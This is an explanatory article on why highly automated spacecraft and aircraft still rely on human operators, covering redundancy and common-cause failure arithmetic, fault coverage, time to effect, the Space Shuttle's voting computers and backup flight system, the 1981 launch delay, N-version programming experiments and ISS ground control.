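# Why highly automated spacecraft and aircraft still need human operators

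## What redundancy does, and what operators do

Computers fly modern spacecraft and airliners for most of a mission or flight, holding course, managing power and correcting small disturbances without human input. The vehicles also carry spares of nearly every important part, including second and third computers, extra sensors and more thrusters than any manoeuvre needs. Engineers call this redundancy, which means having more units than a function needs so that the system survives the loss of some. Yet airliners still fly with two pilots, and space agencies keep teams on the ground to watch data from their spacecraft. Technicians and programmers support both by repairing the hardware and rewriting the software.

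There is a simple argument that human operators are unnecessary. An automated system doesn't need anyone to run it while it works, and with enough backups it keeps working when parts fail.

Parts of this argument are right, and safety rules already depend on them. NASA's *HR-39*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft, states that any function whose loss would be catastrophic must be able to run without contact with Earth. NASA's guidance on the rule adds that the spacecraft must be able to make itself safe if the crew is absent or incapacitated. The case for human operators therefore cannot rest on the idea that lives should never be left to a machine, since NASA requires that option for some functions. It is doubtful, though, that a system needs nobody at all just because it can look after itself for some time through failures its designers foresaw.

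### Five jobs

The word "operator" suggests someone steering, which is a small part of the work. People do at least five different jobs for an automated vehicle:

- Monitoring means watching the vehicle's data for an anomaly, which is any behaviour that departs from what people expected.
- Deciding means choosing goals and weighing risks, for instance whether to go ahead with a docking or give up a landing site.
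- Intervening by hand means taking over a task that the automation normally does, as the commander of Boeing's Starliner capsule did in 2024 when thrusters dropped out near the International Space Station.
- Diagnosing the unforeseen means working out what has gone wrong when no procedure and no onboard program fits the symptoms.
- Maintaining and reprogramming means swapping failed parts, and sending new software or data to a vehicle that is already in flight.

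Some operators sit in the cockpit or capsule. Others are flight controllers on the ground, who each monitor and command one of a spacecraft's systems. Most operators work by supervisory control, which means they set goals for an automated system, watch it and step in when necessary, without steering it moment by moment.

Supervisory control comes in degrees. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020) reproduces a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At step 1 a person does everything. At step 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if a person approves. At step 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, and at step 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At step 10 the computer also decides whether to report. One aircraft can operate at several steps at once, with its stabilising software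 near the top of the scale and the choice of a diversion airport near the bottom.

How much human work is left depends largely on what one counts. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) examined how a crewed Mars ship could look after itself while its crew was on the surface, starting with how often today's systems need people. It found that avionics (a vehicle's computers and other electronics) in steady running went weeks between human commands and months between unplanned interventions, but that the ground needed fresh data every few minutes. Such a system already runs itself if one counts only commands, but people still have to check it far too often to call it independent of them.

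The same study describes what happens after an avionics box fails. Ground controllers first pull detailed logs from the box to look for a cause and try to judge whether the failure is permanent. Then they switch the power off and on again. If the box still doesn't work, they ask the crew to replace it or the broken component inside it. Only the replacement has to be done by hand, and none of these steps involves piloting.

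### How a vehicle handles a failure by itself

Onboard software completes much of the response to a failure before anyone on the ground sees it. This software, called fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), finds a failed part, shuts it off and switches to another.

Finding the failed unit is harder than switching to a spare. Each unit can have a built-in self-test, but the designers of the Space Shuttle distrusted this approach. According to *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, part of NASA's account of the Shuttle's electronics, test circuits on earlier spacecraft had themselves broken and led people to false conclusions about the units they were testing. The designers preferred voting, which compares the outputs of redundant units and overrules the one that disagrees. Voting needs at least three units, because a disagreement between two doesn't show which one is wrong. After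 one of the three fails, the remaining two have the same problem, so a system that has to identify a second failure needs a fourth unit.

The Shuttle had to cope with that second failure because of a standard called fail operational/fail safe. The avionics had to remain fully capable of carrying out the mission after any single failure, and of bringing the vehicle back to a runway after any two. This standard was based on an older NASA rule that a crew had to abort its mission unless at least two means of safe return were available. Under that rule, a vehicle with a single spare would have to come home after its first fault, and the programme could not sustain frequent aborts.

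Fault tolerance is the number of further failures a system can have and still do its job safely. A fail operational/fail safe vehicle starts its flight with a fault tolerance of two, and each failure reduces it by one. The hardware can handle the first failure without help, but there is still a decision to make about whether to continue with less margin. Designers can write rules for some of these decisions beforehand, and whoever is responsible for the mission on the day makes the rest.

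Uncrewed spacecraft often have another fallback called safe mode, a minimal state that they enter after a serious fault to maintain power and contact while they wait for instructions. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a bulletin for spacecraft designers, describes it as a reduced version of the main flight software, for purposes such as restoring power and communications or saving fuel. Safe mode doesn't remove the need for people, because someone still has to send the instructions.

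### What backups buy

Harden reminds designers at NASA, in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, that each extra unit adds weight, takes up space and costs money. It is therefore worth working out what benefit it brings.

If any one of three units can do a job alone, and each fails independently with probability 0.001 per flight, the chance that all three fail on the same flight is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. A fleet making a thousand flights a day would go about 2,700 years, on average, before this first happened. If this calculation covered every way the system could fail, the argument for removing human operators would be very strong.

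The weak point of redundancy is the assumption that units fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several redundant units together. NASA's risk-assessment course, *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, gives the example of two valves on redundant lines. They have a similar design and manufacturer and share a duty cycle and environment, so the chance of losing both is higher than their independent failure rates would suggest. Maintenance can have the same effect. O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* describes Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engined airliner carrying 172 people from Miami towards the Bahamas. All three engines failed from loss of oil because O-ring seals were missing. Having three engines protects well against a worn bearing in one of them, but hardly at all against a mechanic making the same omission on all three.

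The usual way to put common causes into the sums is the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto standard since IEC 61508, an international safety standard, took it up. It has one extra parameter, β, the share of a unit's failures whose cause strikes every other unit as well. If each unit fails with probability q, then for three units

P(total loss) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]³.

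With q = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.05 × 0.001 = 5×10⁻⁵ and the second is about 9×10⁻¹⁰, small enough to ignore. Total loss therefore occurs about once in 20,000 flights, some 50,000 times as often as when failures are assumed to be independent. Practically every total loss comes from the shared causes that account for one unit failure in twenty.

Adding a fourth unit, or even a tenth, does not help, because it shrinks only the second term, which was already negligible. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, states that no amount of redundancy can push the probability of total failure below that of the common cause. He also puts the typical share of common causes at 10% of all failures, twice the figure used above, which would raise the result to 10⁻⁴. For these units to get back to one in a billion, β would have to be one in a million.

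The model is crude because it assumes that every common cause disables all the units, when some would leave one or two working. But its basic division of failures into two kinds is still used. *Expected Time to Failure of a Parallel System* (Reistle and Brehm, 2026), from NASA's Johnson Space Center, starts from it.

A single unit fails once in a thousand flights and three units with β = 5% fail once in 20,000, so the backups make the system twenty times safer. If the units failed independently, it would be a million times safer. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second unit, which fits Jones's advice that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little. These figures don't support the claim that "redundancy backfires", which *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* (Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais, 2009) attributes to several influential articles.

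### Different backups, and the trouble with software

The obvious remedy is dissimilar redundancy, which means using backups of a different design from the primary, so that one design flaw is less likely to disable both. NASA's *HR-31*, which requires crewed spacecraft to survive any single failure, gives the Russian Soyuz capsule as an example. Soyuz has a backup parachute, and it can fall back on a simpler ballistic re-entry if it loses its main attitude control on the way home. *HR-31* also warns that different designs can share a weakness. If two dissimilar systems get their power through the same conduit, cutting it will disable both.

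Stored spare parts also give only partial protection against common cause failures. Jones's *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* distinguishes a single outside event, such as a power surge, from a shared defect that makes units fail in the same way at different times. Stored spares survive the outside event because they are not connected when it happens, but they have the same defect as the units they replace.

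Software is the hardest case for redundancy because copies of a program are more alike than copies of a physical part, such as a valve. NASA (2022) teaches its engineers that a fault in software running on redundant computers would normally affect all of them in the same way at the same time. Voting can't catch such a fault because the computers all agree on the same wrong result. NASA calls this the "most insidious" failure mode in its guidance on single failures, since the redundancy software cannot trace the problem to any one device.

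In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop examined 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 85% of them and stopped in only 15%. Wrong output is harder to detect, because a simple timer can catch a computer that has stopped, while one producing wrong output appears to be working normally. Rebooting would have fixed about 7% of the incidents. In 40%, the problem was missing code, often because nobody had thought of the situation, and Prokop judged that 16% involved something the project could not reasonably have known beforehand. She notes that several of these classifications are subjective. The incidents are also ones that ended badly or nearly did, so they show what serious software failures look like but not how often software fails.

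A second program written by another team would solve only part of the problem. Prokop cites an experiment by Susan Brilliant, John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote separate versions from one specification, and the versions failed together substantially more often than independent programs would have. If the specification omits something, every team working from it is likely to omit it too. Prokop recommends that a dissimilar backup start from different requirements and go through different tests.

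### Good spares that nobody switches to

The calculations so far have assumed that a system with one good unit left will use it, which is often the difficult part. Fault coverage is the probability that, when a fault occurs, the system detects it, isolates it correctly and recovers. A fault that isn't handled this way can spread and bring down the whole system while good spares go unused. *Imperfect Fault Coverage*, a textbook chapter, dates the recognition of this problem to 1969.

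Wu, in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, shows that for very reliable units on short missions a simple formula dominates the result:

P(unhandled fault) ≈ n × q × (1 − c),

where n is the number of units, q the probability that any one of them fails, and c the coverage of the first fault. With three units, q = 0.001 and 99% coverage, this is 3 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 3×10⁻⁵. It is again tens of thousands of times larger than 10⁻⁹. Coverage would have to reach about 99.99997% before this term shrank to one in a billion.

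The formula multiplies by the number of units, so each extra unit adds another possible failure that the system could mishandle. The table compares the three calculations for units that each fail with probability 0.001 per flight, when any one working unit is enough.

| Units | All fail, independent causes only | Total loss with β = 5% | Unhandled fault with 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁵ |
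| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 5.0×10⁻⁵ | 4×10⁻⁵ |

The last column makes larger groups look slightly worse than they are, because coverage depends on how many units there are to compare. Wu took coverage values from test data on a flight control system: 0.992 with four units voting, 0.99 with three, 0.89 when only two remained and the system could only compare them, and 0.75 for a single unit checking itself. Going from two units to three cuts the chance of a mishandled fault by a factor of about seven (2 × 0.11 against 3 × 0.01). The third unit is worth having mainly because it can settle a disagreement. A fourth adds too little coverage to offset the added chance of a fault (4 × 0.008 against 3 × 0.01), and Wu found that cutting the system from four units to three made it slightly more reliable.

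The best number of units is small, but it varies with the system. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* puts it at four where voting selects among the units, and at two where each unit has its own coverage level. Wu also warns that coverage depends heavily on the situation and on time, and is difficult to estimate, so differences in the third decimal place mean little.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

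When both effects are included, a system of three good units with respectable values for β and coverage still has a probability of roughly 8×10⁻⁵ per flight, or about one flight in 12,000, of a failure that the backups do not handle. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, and a real system could do much better or worse. The remaining risk is hard to eliminate.

The arithmetic shows that redundancy leaves some failures uncovered, but it does not show that a pilot or flight controller could do anything about them, so it does not establish that people are necessary. If a structural part breaks, there may be nothing anyone can do. A common cause can also disable both the automation and the human backup. NASA's guidance on single failures describes a crew member who takes manual control through part of the same software that is misbehaving, so what looks like an independent backup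 may fail along with the rest.

People also cause failures. Eleven per cent of Prokop's incidents began with a command or other input from an operator, including the mistaken command that ended the Viking 1 mission on Mars in 1982. In another of these incidents, on Apollo 8 in 1968, operator input wiped part of the spacecraft's computer memory, and people then corrected the problem manually. The Aerospace Corporation repeats the psychologist James Reason's point that automation moves human error from the operator to the designer, the maintenance staff and the supervisor who has to deal with the automation's failures. It also repeats Sheridan's warning that giving a human the final say is not always the safest arrangement.

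A fair test would treat the operator as one more component, with a coverage and a failure rate. If people rescue half of the flights in that remainder of 8×10⁻⁵, they save 4×10⁻⁵ per flight, or one flight in 25,000. If they also wreck more than one in 25,000 flights that would otherwise have gone well, the vehicle is safer without them. This standard is demanding, and becomes harder to meet as the automation improves. It applies mainly to people who can take over the controls. A technician who replaces a worn seal, or a programmer who finds the missing code before the next flight, works on β and c directly and has time to check the work.

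There is little general evidence on how often people recover from the failures that redundancy doesn't handle. Prokop left for further study the question of whether a human, a dissimilar backup or an independent monitor would have saved each of her 55 cases. The answer has to come from examining particular vehicles and failures, starting with how much time anyone had to respond.

### Time to effect

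Time to effect is the time between a failure and the harm it will do if nobody acts. Noticing the fault, understanding it, choosing what to do, and doing it must all fit within that time. A team on the ground must also wait for data to arrive and for its commands to travel back, and a spacecraft behind a planet may be out of contact.

Some failures leave too little time for a person to respond, however well trained. On the Shuttle, an erroneous command that drove a control surface to its limit could break up the vehicle if it lasted for as little as 10 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the phase of flight. The designers therefore made that part of the failure response fully automatic. Sheridan's rule of thumb, which the Aerospace Corporation also cites, is that humans can handle only control tasks slower than about one cycle per second.

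Other failures leave more time to respond. Badger and colleagues use a measure closely related to time to effect, called time to criticality, which starts at the first sign of a problem and ends when the problem critically affects operations, assuming that no human responds. The two measures differ when a fault stays hidden at first, because part of the time to effect passes before anyone could notice the problem. They give a time to criticality of seconds for present-day avionics faults that need an immediate response, and of minutes to days for a communications failure, depending on when it happens.

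Operators can help with a fault only if they have time to act. In 2004, repeated computer resets on the Mars rover Spirit caused a temporary loss of communication. The rover was parked, so it lost only some days of work. In 2019, resets shut down the engine of the Israeli lunar lander Beresheet during its descent, destroying the spacecraft before anyone could help. Prokop's list includes both incidents.

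NASA's requirement on single failures takes recovery time into account. A spacecraft with no backup for a piece of software still counts as failure tolerant if it can recover from a fault before the fault can do harm. Restarting a flight computer may be fast enough in quiet orbit but too slow during a critical manoeuvre. NASA calls situations where no recovery is fast enough "blackout zones", and for these the developer must either add a backup that controls the hazard completely or formally ask NASA to accept the risk. One backup NASA suggests is to let the crew bypass the software and control the flight systems directly, but this is only worth installing if the crew would have time to use it.

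Roughly speaking, automation has to handle failures that do their harm within a second or so. A crew can deal with some of those that take from several seconds to minutes, provided it is paying attention and understands what it sees. A ground team needs longer, and how much longer depends on distance and on whether it has contact. Operators need enough time for their skill to make a difference, though having it does not guarantee a good decision.

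Designers can move a failure from one group to another by lengthening the time to criticality. Badger and colleagues point to safing, in which the spacecraft cuts back or shuts off a faulty subsystem to protect the critical ones. Safe mode applies the same approach to the whole spacecraft. The onboard software takes the steps that must happen within seconds, and a team on Earth then has days to read the data, debate the cause and write a fix.

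## The Space Shuttle's five computers

NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, could not fly through the atmosphere without working computers. Its airframe was unstable, and Hanaway and Moorehead explain in *Space Shuttle Avionics System* (1989) that no pilot could hold it steady during ascent or re-entry, even briefly, unless computers constantly corrected its motion. The pilots' controls sent signals to those computers and had no mechanical link to the control surfaces. Apollo crews could bypass the electronics and fire the thrusters directly, according to Chevers in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, but Shuttle crews could not.

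A wrong command to a control surface could break up the Shuttle within a fraction of a second, too fast for the crew to react. The designers considered having one computer fly the Shuttle with another on standby, and a separate device that would sense dangerous acceleration and switch control to the standby. They dropped this idea partly because the warning signs differed from one phase of flight to the next. They decided instead to stop wrong commands from moving the surface.

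### Four computers in step

During ascent and re-entry, four identical IBM computers ran the same software on the same sensor data. Each critical actuator, a hydraulic device that moves a control surface, received one command from each computer and combined the four by hydraulic force. If one computer commanded a violent movement, the pressure from the other three overpowered it.

The voting therefore happened in the hydraulics, after the commands had left the computers. In *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, a 1976 IBM design paper, Sklaroff points out that this meant a failed computer could keep sending wrong commands for any number of cycles without harming the vehicle. The actuators countered the wrong commands at once, which left time to work out which computer had failed.

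For this to work, the healthy computers had to send matching commands. NASA's engineers first thought the computers could run separately and compare answers now and then, but small differences between their clocks soon put them out of step. Tomayko (1988), in *Computers in Spaceflight*, calls synchronization the hardest task in producing the Shuttle's electronics. The eventual solution had two parts:

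- At every input, output and change of program module, each computer sent the others a three-bit code and waited up to four milliseconds for theirs. If a code was wrong or late, the other computers ignored the sender from then on.
- About six times a second, the computers exchanged a summary of their latest commands. Tomayko writes that three mismatches in a row marked a computer as failed. Sklaroff's earlier paper gives two, so the rule may have changed during development.

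When at least two computers voted against another, a warning appeared in the cockpit, but the crew had to cut the power to the failed computer themselves. NASA left out automatic shutdown because a software error common to all the computers might have switched them all off.

After one failure, the three remaining computers could still vote. After a second, the remaining two could not settle a disagreement by voting, so each had to rely on testing itself. Sklaroff reports that the self-tests that fitted within the flight program's limits covered about 89% of the critical hardware in the central processor, excluding memory and power supply. He also calculated that a pair that identified the failed computer only half the time would be no safer than a single computer. Two opposing commands could similarly leave the actuators in a standoff until someone reset one of the channels by hand.

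Tomayko cites reliability projections that aircraft of this type would be lost three times in a million flights with three computers, but only four times in a billion with four. This 750-fold improvement from one extra computer is plausible only if the computers fail independently.

### Failures the set could handle

The arrangement had an early test in 1977, when NASA released the prototype orbiter *Enterprise* from the back of a Boeing 747 to practise landing. On the first free flight, one computer lost synchronization at the moment of separation. The other three kept the orbiter flying, and it handled well, according to a flight report published by the NASA Office of Logic Design. The crew switched the failed computer to standby and then to halt, followed a procedure that included turning off an amplifier and pulling several circuit breakers, and landed safely.

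Two months earlier, another of the computers had stopped during checks before a flight. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Space Shuttle Computers and Avionics*, engineers could neither reproduce the fault nor determine its cause. A spare can cover a failure like this even if nobody understands it, at least until it happens again. The same collection describes how upgraded computers in the 1990s detected and corrected some 1,400 memory errors in orbit, a job no operator could have done as well.

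### A fifth computer with different software

None of this protected the Shuttle from a mistake in the software that all four computers shared, and testing could not rule out such a mistake. In *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, Humphrey and Price estimate that trying every combination of branches in the first mission's software would have taken more than 10,000 years of computer time.

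The Shuttle already had a fifth computer, which handled less critical work. Chevers recounts that a panel reviewing the plans for the glide tests thought it an unnecessary risk to fly without a backup, given the complicated synchronization and the lack of direct manual control. NASA therefore had a separate flight program written for the fifth computer. The first version took up about 12,000 words of computer memory and was meant to steady the vehicle long enough for the crew to bail out. The version for orbital flight grew to almost 100,000 words and could take the Shuttle to orbit or bring it home.

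The backup was only partly dissimilar. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that Rockwell developed it, using a different operating system from the one in IBM's primary software. But the two programs shared the same requirements, programming language and type of computer. Testing wasn't fully separate either. The backup team reused data from the primary system's tests to save money, and in one test the two systems agreed closely but were both wrong. Chevers judges that the error would not have had a major effect on a flight, but it led the backup team to do more of its own checking.

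A pilot engaged the backup by pressing a button on the hand controller. An early proposal would have made the switch automatic, but Tomayko reports that designers abandoned the idea because a software fault could trigger the switch too soon. The crew could not return to the primary system after switching, so a mistaken switch would have left them to finish the ascent or landing on one computer with no further backup. The backup followed the flight by reading the data that the primary computers fetched from the sensors. Once that data stopped, the backup could take over safely only for a short time, so the crew had to decide quickly.

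If a software error made all four primary computers send the same violent command, the actuators would obey it, and the vehicle could break up before a pilot pressed the button to engage the backup. The backup could help only with slower failures, such as the primary software halting or steering gradually off course. Automatic switching might have covered some of the faster failures, but a false alarm could then have triggered a switch that nobody could undo.

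### The launch delay of April 1981

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's scheduled first orbital flight, astronauts and technicians started the backup software. It failed to synchronize with the primary computers, and NASA called off the launch. Garman, then deputy chief of the NASA division responsible for the software, explains the cause in detail.

It went back to the moment, some 30 hours earlier, when the first primary computer was starting up. That computer had to choose a start time for its repeating tasks so that they would line up with the vehicle's telemetry, the stream of measurements it sends to the ground. To do so it needed to know the current time. The Shuttle's computers did not normally read their own clocks, because tiny differences between them could make one computer act a cycle before another. They took the time from the first entry in a queue of scheduled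 tasks, which was identical in all of them and always slightly ahead of the true time. The first computer to start was an exception. Its queue was supposed to be empty, and in that case the software read the clock. The fault then developed as follows:

1. About two years before the flight, programmers made a change that ran a shared routine before this calculation. The routine contained a delay, which put an entry in the queue. The software therefore used that entry as the current time, but it was close enough to the truth to do no harm.
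2. About a year later, they lengthened the delay slightly to cure a possible overload elsewhere. This pushed the entry further into the future. There was now a 1 in 67 chance, each time the first computer started, that the start time it calculated would appear to have passed already.
3. When a start time had passed, the operating system moved the task to the next cycle. This happened before the first launch attempt, and almost all the processing in the primary computers then ran one cycle late.
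4. A few tasks got their timing another way and stayed on schedule. One of them collected commands sent up from the ground. Compared with everything else, it now ran one cycle early.
5. The backup software was designed to stop reading any group of data lines on which the primary computers fetched data at unexpected times, in case they had failed. It stopped reading two of the four critical groups, and so could not synchronize.

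The four primary computers all had the same wrong timing, so they agreed with one another and voting could not reveal the fault. The backup system, which ran a program written by another team, exposed it. The engineers first suspected the backup, because the primary system had been running without trouble for almost 30 hours. As with two voting computers, the disagreement showed that one system was wrong but not which one.

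About an hour into the problem, IBM staff began examining copies of the primary computers' memory. Garman recalls in *STS-1 Failure to Sync* that he and other specialists met in a conference room near mission control and talked through the symptoms. By early afternoon they understood most of the problem, but not how the start time could have ended up in the past. They knew that they could test for the fault, that a restart could clear it, and that if the timing was right at start-up, it would stay right during the flight. They couldn't restart the computers that morning because the computers were helping to manage a fully fuelled vehicle on the launch pad. A restart that night cleared the fault, and the Shuttle launched on Sunday, 12 April. About eight hours after lift-off, an IBM analyst worked out how the start time had ended up in the past.

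Testing had missed the fault for several reasons. The second change came late in the test programme, and most simulations skipped the slow start-up from scratch. Even a full start-up could reveal the fault only if the laboratory had an accurate model of the telemetry system or was running both programs, and then the fault would appear only about once in 67 attempts. Garman says it apparently appeared in one laboratory about four months before the flight. A tester who saw it would have been tempted to try again and, when everything worked, to blame the equipment.

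Chevers writes that later analysis showed the mission could have flown safely with the fault, because the backup would have corrected itself after taking control. People therefore did not save the spacecraft in this case. They had also introduced the error, partly while trying to fix something else. Garman attributes part of the delay to the backup itself, because programmers had changed the primary software's timing late in development to suit it and had not converted every task. The engineers contributed an explanation good enough to justify launching two days later. They needed hours to reach it, which they had because the Shuttle was still on the ground.

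### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The backup was an attempt to protect the Shuttle from software errors by writing the program twice. N-version programming extends this idea. Several teams write the same program independently, and an automatic voter takes the majority answer, so no human has to choose between the versions. How well this works depends on how often the versions fail on the same input.

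Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

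Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the million cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the published failure rates imply this would have happened about 126 times, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is the corner. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

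Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They argued that the experiment was a small class project with inadequate testing and too little control over how the programmers worked, and that their own work had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programs' failure rates were lower than any the UCLA experiments had published, and that the UCLA group had never tested statistically for independence. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reached the same conclusion and had one of their critics on the team. The reply is one side's account, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss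 as coming from a careless class project. The objection about scale is stronger, because the programs in the original experiment were no longer than about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

A second program may still be useful despite the experiment's results. According to figures in the reply, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs voting, about 17 times lower. The published data imply that if failures were independent, the rate for three programs would be roughly one in a million, more than 600 times lower than for a single program. Identical hardware units show a similar pattern when some of their failures have a common cause.

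Cost used to be the main practical obstacle to writing many versions of the same program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. However, the lower cost does not make the versions' mistakes independent.

Two programs can be enough if the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. The Shuttle could not stop safely during ascent or re-entry, so someone had to choose which program to trust.

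### A backup that nobody needed

Chevers reported around 1983 that no crew had needed the backup in flight. NASA had dropped a plan to test it in orbit, partly because the schedule was full and partly because it was confident the backup would work. The fact that no crew had needed the backup counts in favour of the primary software, but it also raises the question of whether the backup was worth having.

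The backup had drawbacks. Tomayko records that 60 engineers were still working on it in 1983. A 1986 review summarized by the NASA Office of Logic Design found 19 ways that faults in the backup's own hardware could cause the loss of the crew or vehicle. Garman told Tomayko that NASA "probably did more damage to the system as a whole" by adding it, because the primary software's developers no longer felt that the crew's survival depended on their work alone.

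But a backup for rare disasters will usually go unused even if it is worth having. If an event has not happened in *n* flights, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a perfect record over all 135 Shuttle missions could not have ruled out a total failure of the primary software once in 45 flights. The record is even weaker evidence of whether the backup would have worked, since no crew had used it in the conditions it was built for.

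NASA had expected to remove the backup once the test flights were over. Humphrey and Price explain that it stayed because reports of software errors rose and fell with the number of changes to the primary software, and declined slowly even when changes were few. More than half of the primary software's modules were changed during the first 12 flights. NASA also flew with known faults. By June 1983 the list of known exceptions ran to over 200 pages, and crews carried the most important ones on board. Richard Parten, the first head of the Shuttle's software division, told Tomayko that issuing a note was sometimes better than fixing the code, and said, "We are dependent on smart pilots."

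## The International Space Station's ground controllers, and missions beyond their reach

Unlike shuttle crews, who flew their own vehicle home, astronauts on the International Space Station leave most of its operation to people on the ground. Controllers in Houston can command the vast majority of its systems, including the coolant pumps, the solar arrays and the large robotic arm, according to Brian Derkowski, a manager of the station's engineering support, in Defense Media Network's *A Narrative Around the Details*. The crew carries out experiments and makes the repairs that must be done by hand. Astronauts don't usually see the telemetry that controllers use to watch the station, and NASA doesn't expect them to monitor it, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*.

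### The people at the consoles

Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, counts about 70 flight controllers over three daily shifts, with more than 50 at consoles and more than 20 specialists on call. They cover 22 specialties, each with its own console. A second room, the Mission Evaluation Room, has more than 30 engineers from NASA and from Boeing, which built most of the station's American hardware. The controllers operate the station, and the engineers help them diagnose faults. The controllers have about 500 years of combined console experience and the engineers about 161, which add up to the roughly 660 years that NASA's researchers often quote. The same researchers cite "80+ experts", apparently counting everyone at a console in either room but not the specialists on call. Staffing falls a little overnight, but the main control room is never empty.

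Much of the ground controllers' work is routine. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of NASA's autonomy projects, Frank (2019) divides this work into monitoring, planning, execution and fault management. For example, one team plans where the solar arrays should point and another plans the crew's day, and someone has to find the conflicts between the two plans before anyone acts on them.

Each console shows the data for one system. Controllers can call up data from other systems, but nothing on the screen flags when that data becomes relevant, so they rely heavily on listening to voice loops. *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, by Wu, Parisi and colleagues, describes these loops, which are audio channels that each serve a particular group. A station controller follows more than a dozen at once, out of thousands. On one Shuttle flight, a controller saw a measurement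 change abruptly. She listened on the loops for any sign that the crew or other controllers had noticed something, warned a colleague who was monitoring a related system, and went through possible causes with her support staff. She could not have told from her own screen whether the trouble was in her system, in a sensor, or in something that several systems shared.

### After an alarm

NASA has a prepared response for the vast majority of failures that occur in flight, and controllers usually start with it. Vera describes these procedures as "one failure deep". A procedure of this kind assumes that one thing has broken and that the rest of the station is healthy. It does not cover a second failure on top of the first, and it can be the wrong response if the alarm has a different cause from the one its writers had in mind. Controllers therefore have to think beyond the procedure while they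 are carrying it out. Vera lists four things they consider:

- Time to effect, which limits how long they can spend on a diagnosis.
- The next worst outcome, meaning the further failure that would now do the most harm, so that they can prepare for it.
- Common cause, meaning whether a single fault explains several alarms, and whether it also threatens the backup they are about to rely on.
- Confirming cues, meaning other readings that should have changed if their diagnosis is right.

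Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in the first minute after its launch in 1969, and alarms in the capsule indicated that the whole electrical system had failed. The telemetry reaching Houston became apparently random numbers. Within a few minutes, a flight controller recognised the pattern, which he had seen by chance in an earlier test, and realised that the fault was confined to the equipment that prepared measurements for transmission. The crew switched that equipment to its secondary power source and the readings came back. The recovery depended on the controller having seen the pattern before, which a control room cannot count on.

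Other problems require a larger group. A few hours before Apollo 14's landing in 1971, controllers noticed that the lunar module's computer had received an abort command that nobody had given. If uncorrected, the command would have aborted the descent. The crew could clear it by tapping the panel around the abort button, which suggested that there was loose metal inside the switch. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a procedure to make the computer ignore the switch. The procedure led to crashes in several simulated landings, so the teams revised it, tested it again and sent it to the crew. The crew carried it out by hand during the descent.

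For urgent problems on the station, NASA can add Team 4, a fourth group alongside the three regular shifts. A flight director leads the team, which works with engineers and hardware suppliers in a separate conference room while the regular controllers keep the station running.

### How often this happens

NASA's researchers have published several counts of anomalies, which measure different things.

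| Count | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 660 | Station alarms that call for immediate action by crew or ground to avoid injury, death or damage | 29 a year |
| 68 | High-priority "items for investigation" on the station | Under 4 a year |
| 33 | Station incidents in vehicle systems that needed urgent diagnosis | 1.7 a year |
| 362 | All anomalies on the 11 crewed Apollo missions | 33 a mission |
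| 35 | Apollo anomalies that were significant and needed urgent diagnosis | 3 a mission |

On these averages, the station has about 17 serious alarms for every incident that needs urgent diagnosis, though a single fault can set off dozens of alarms.

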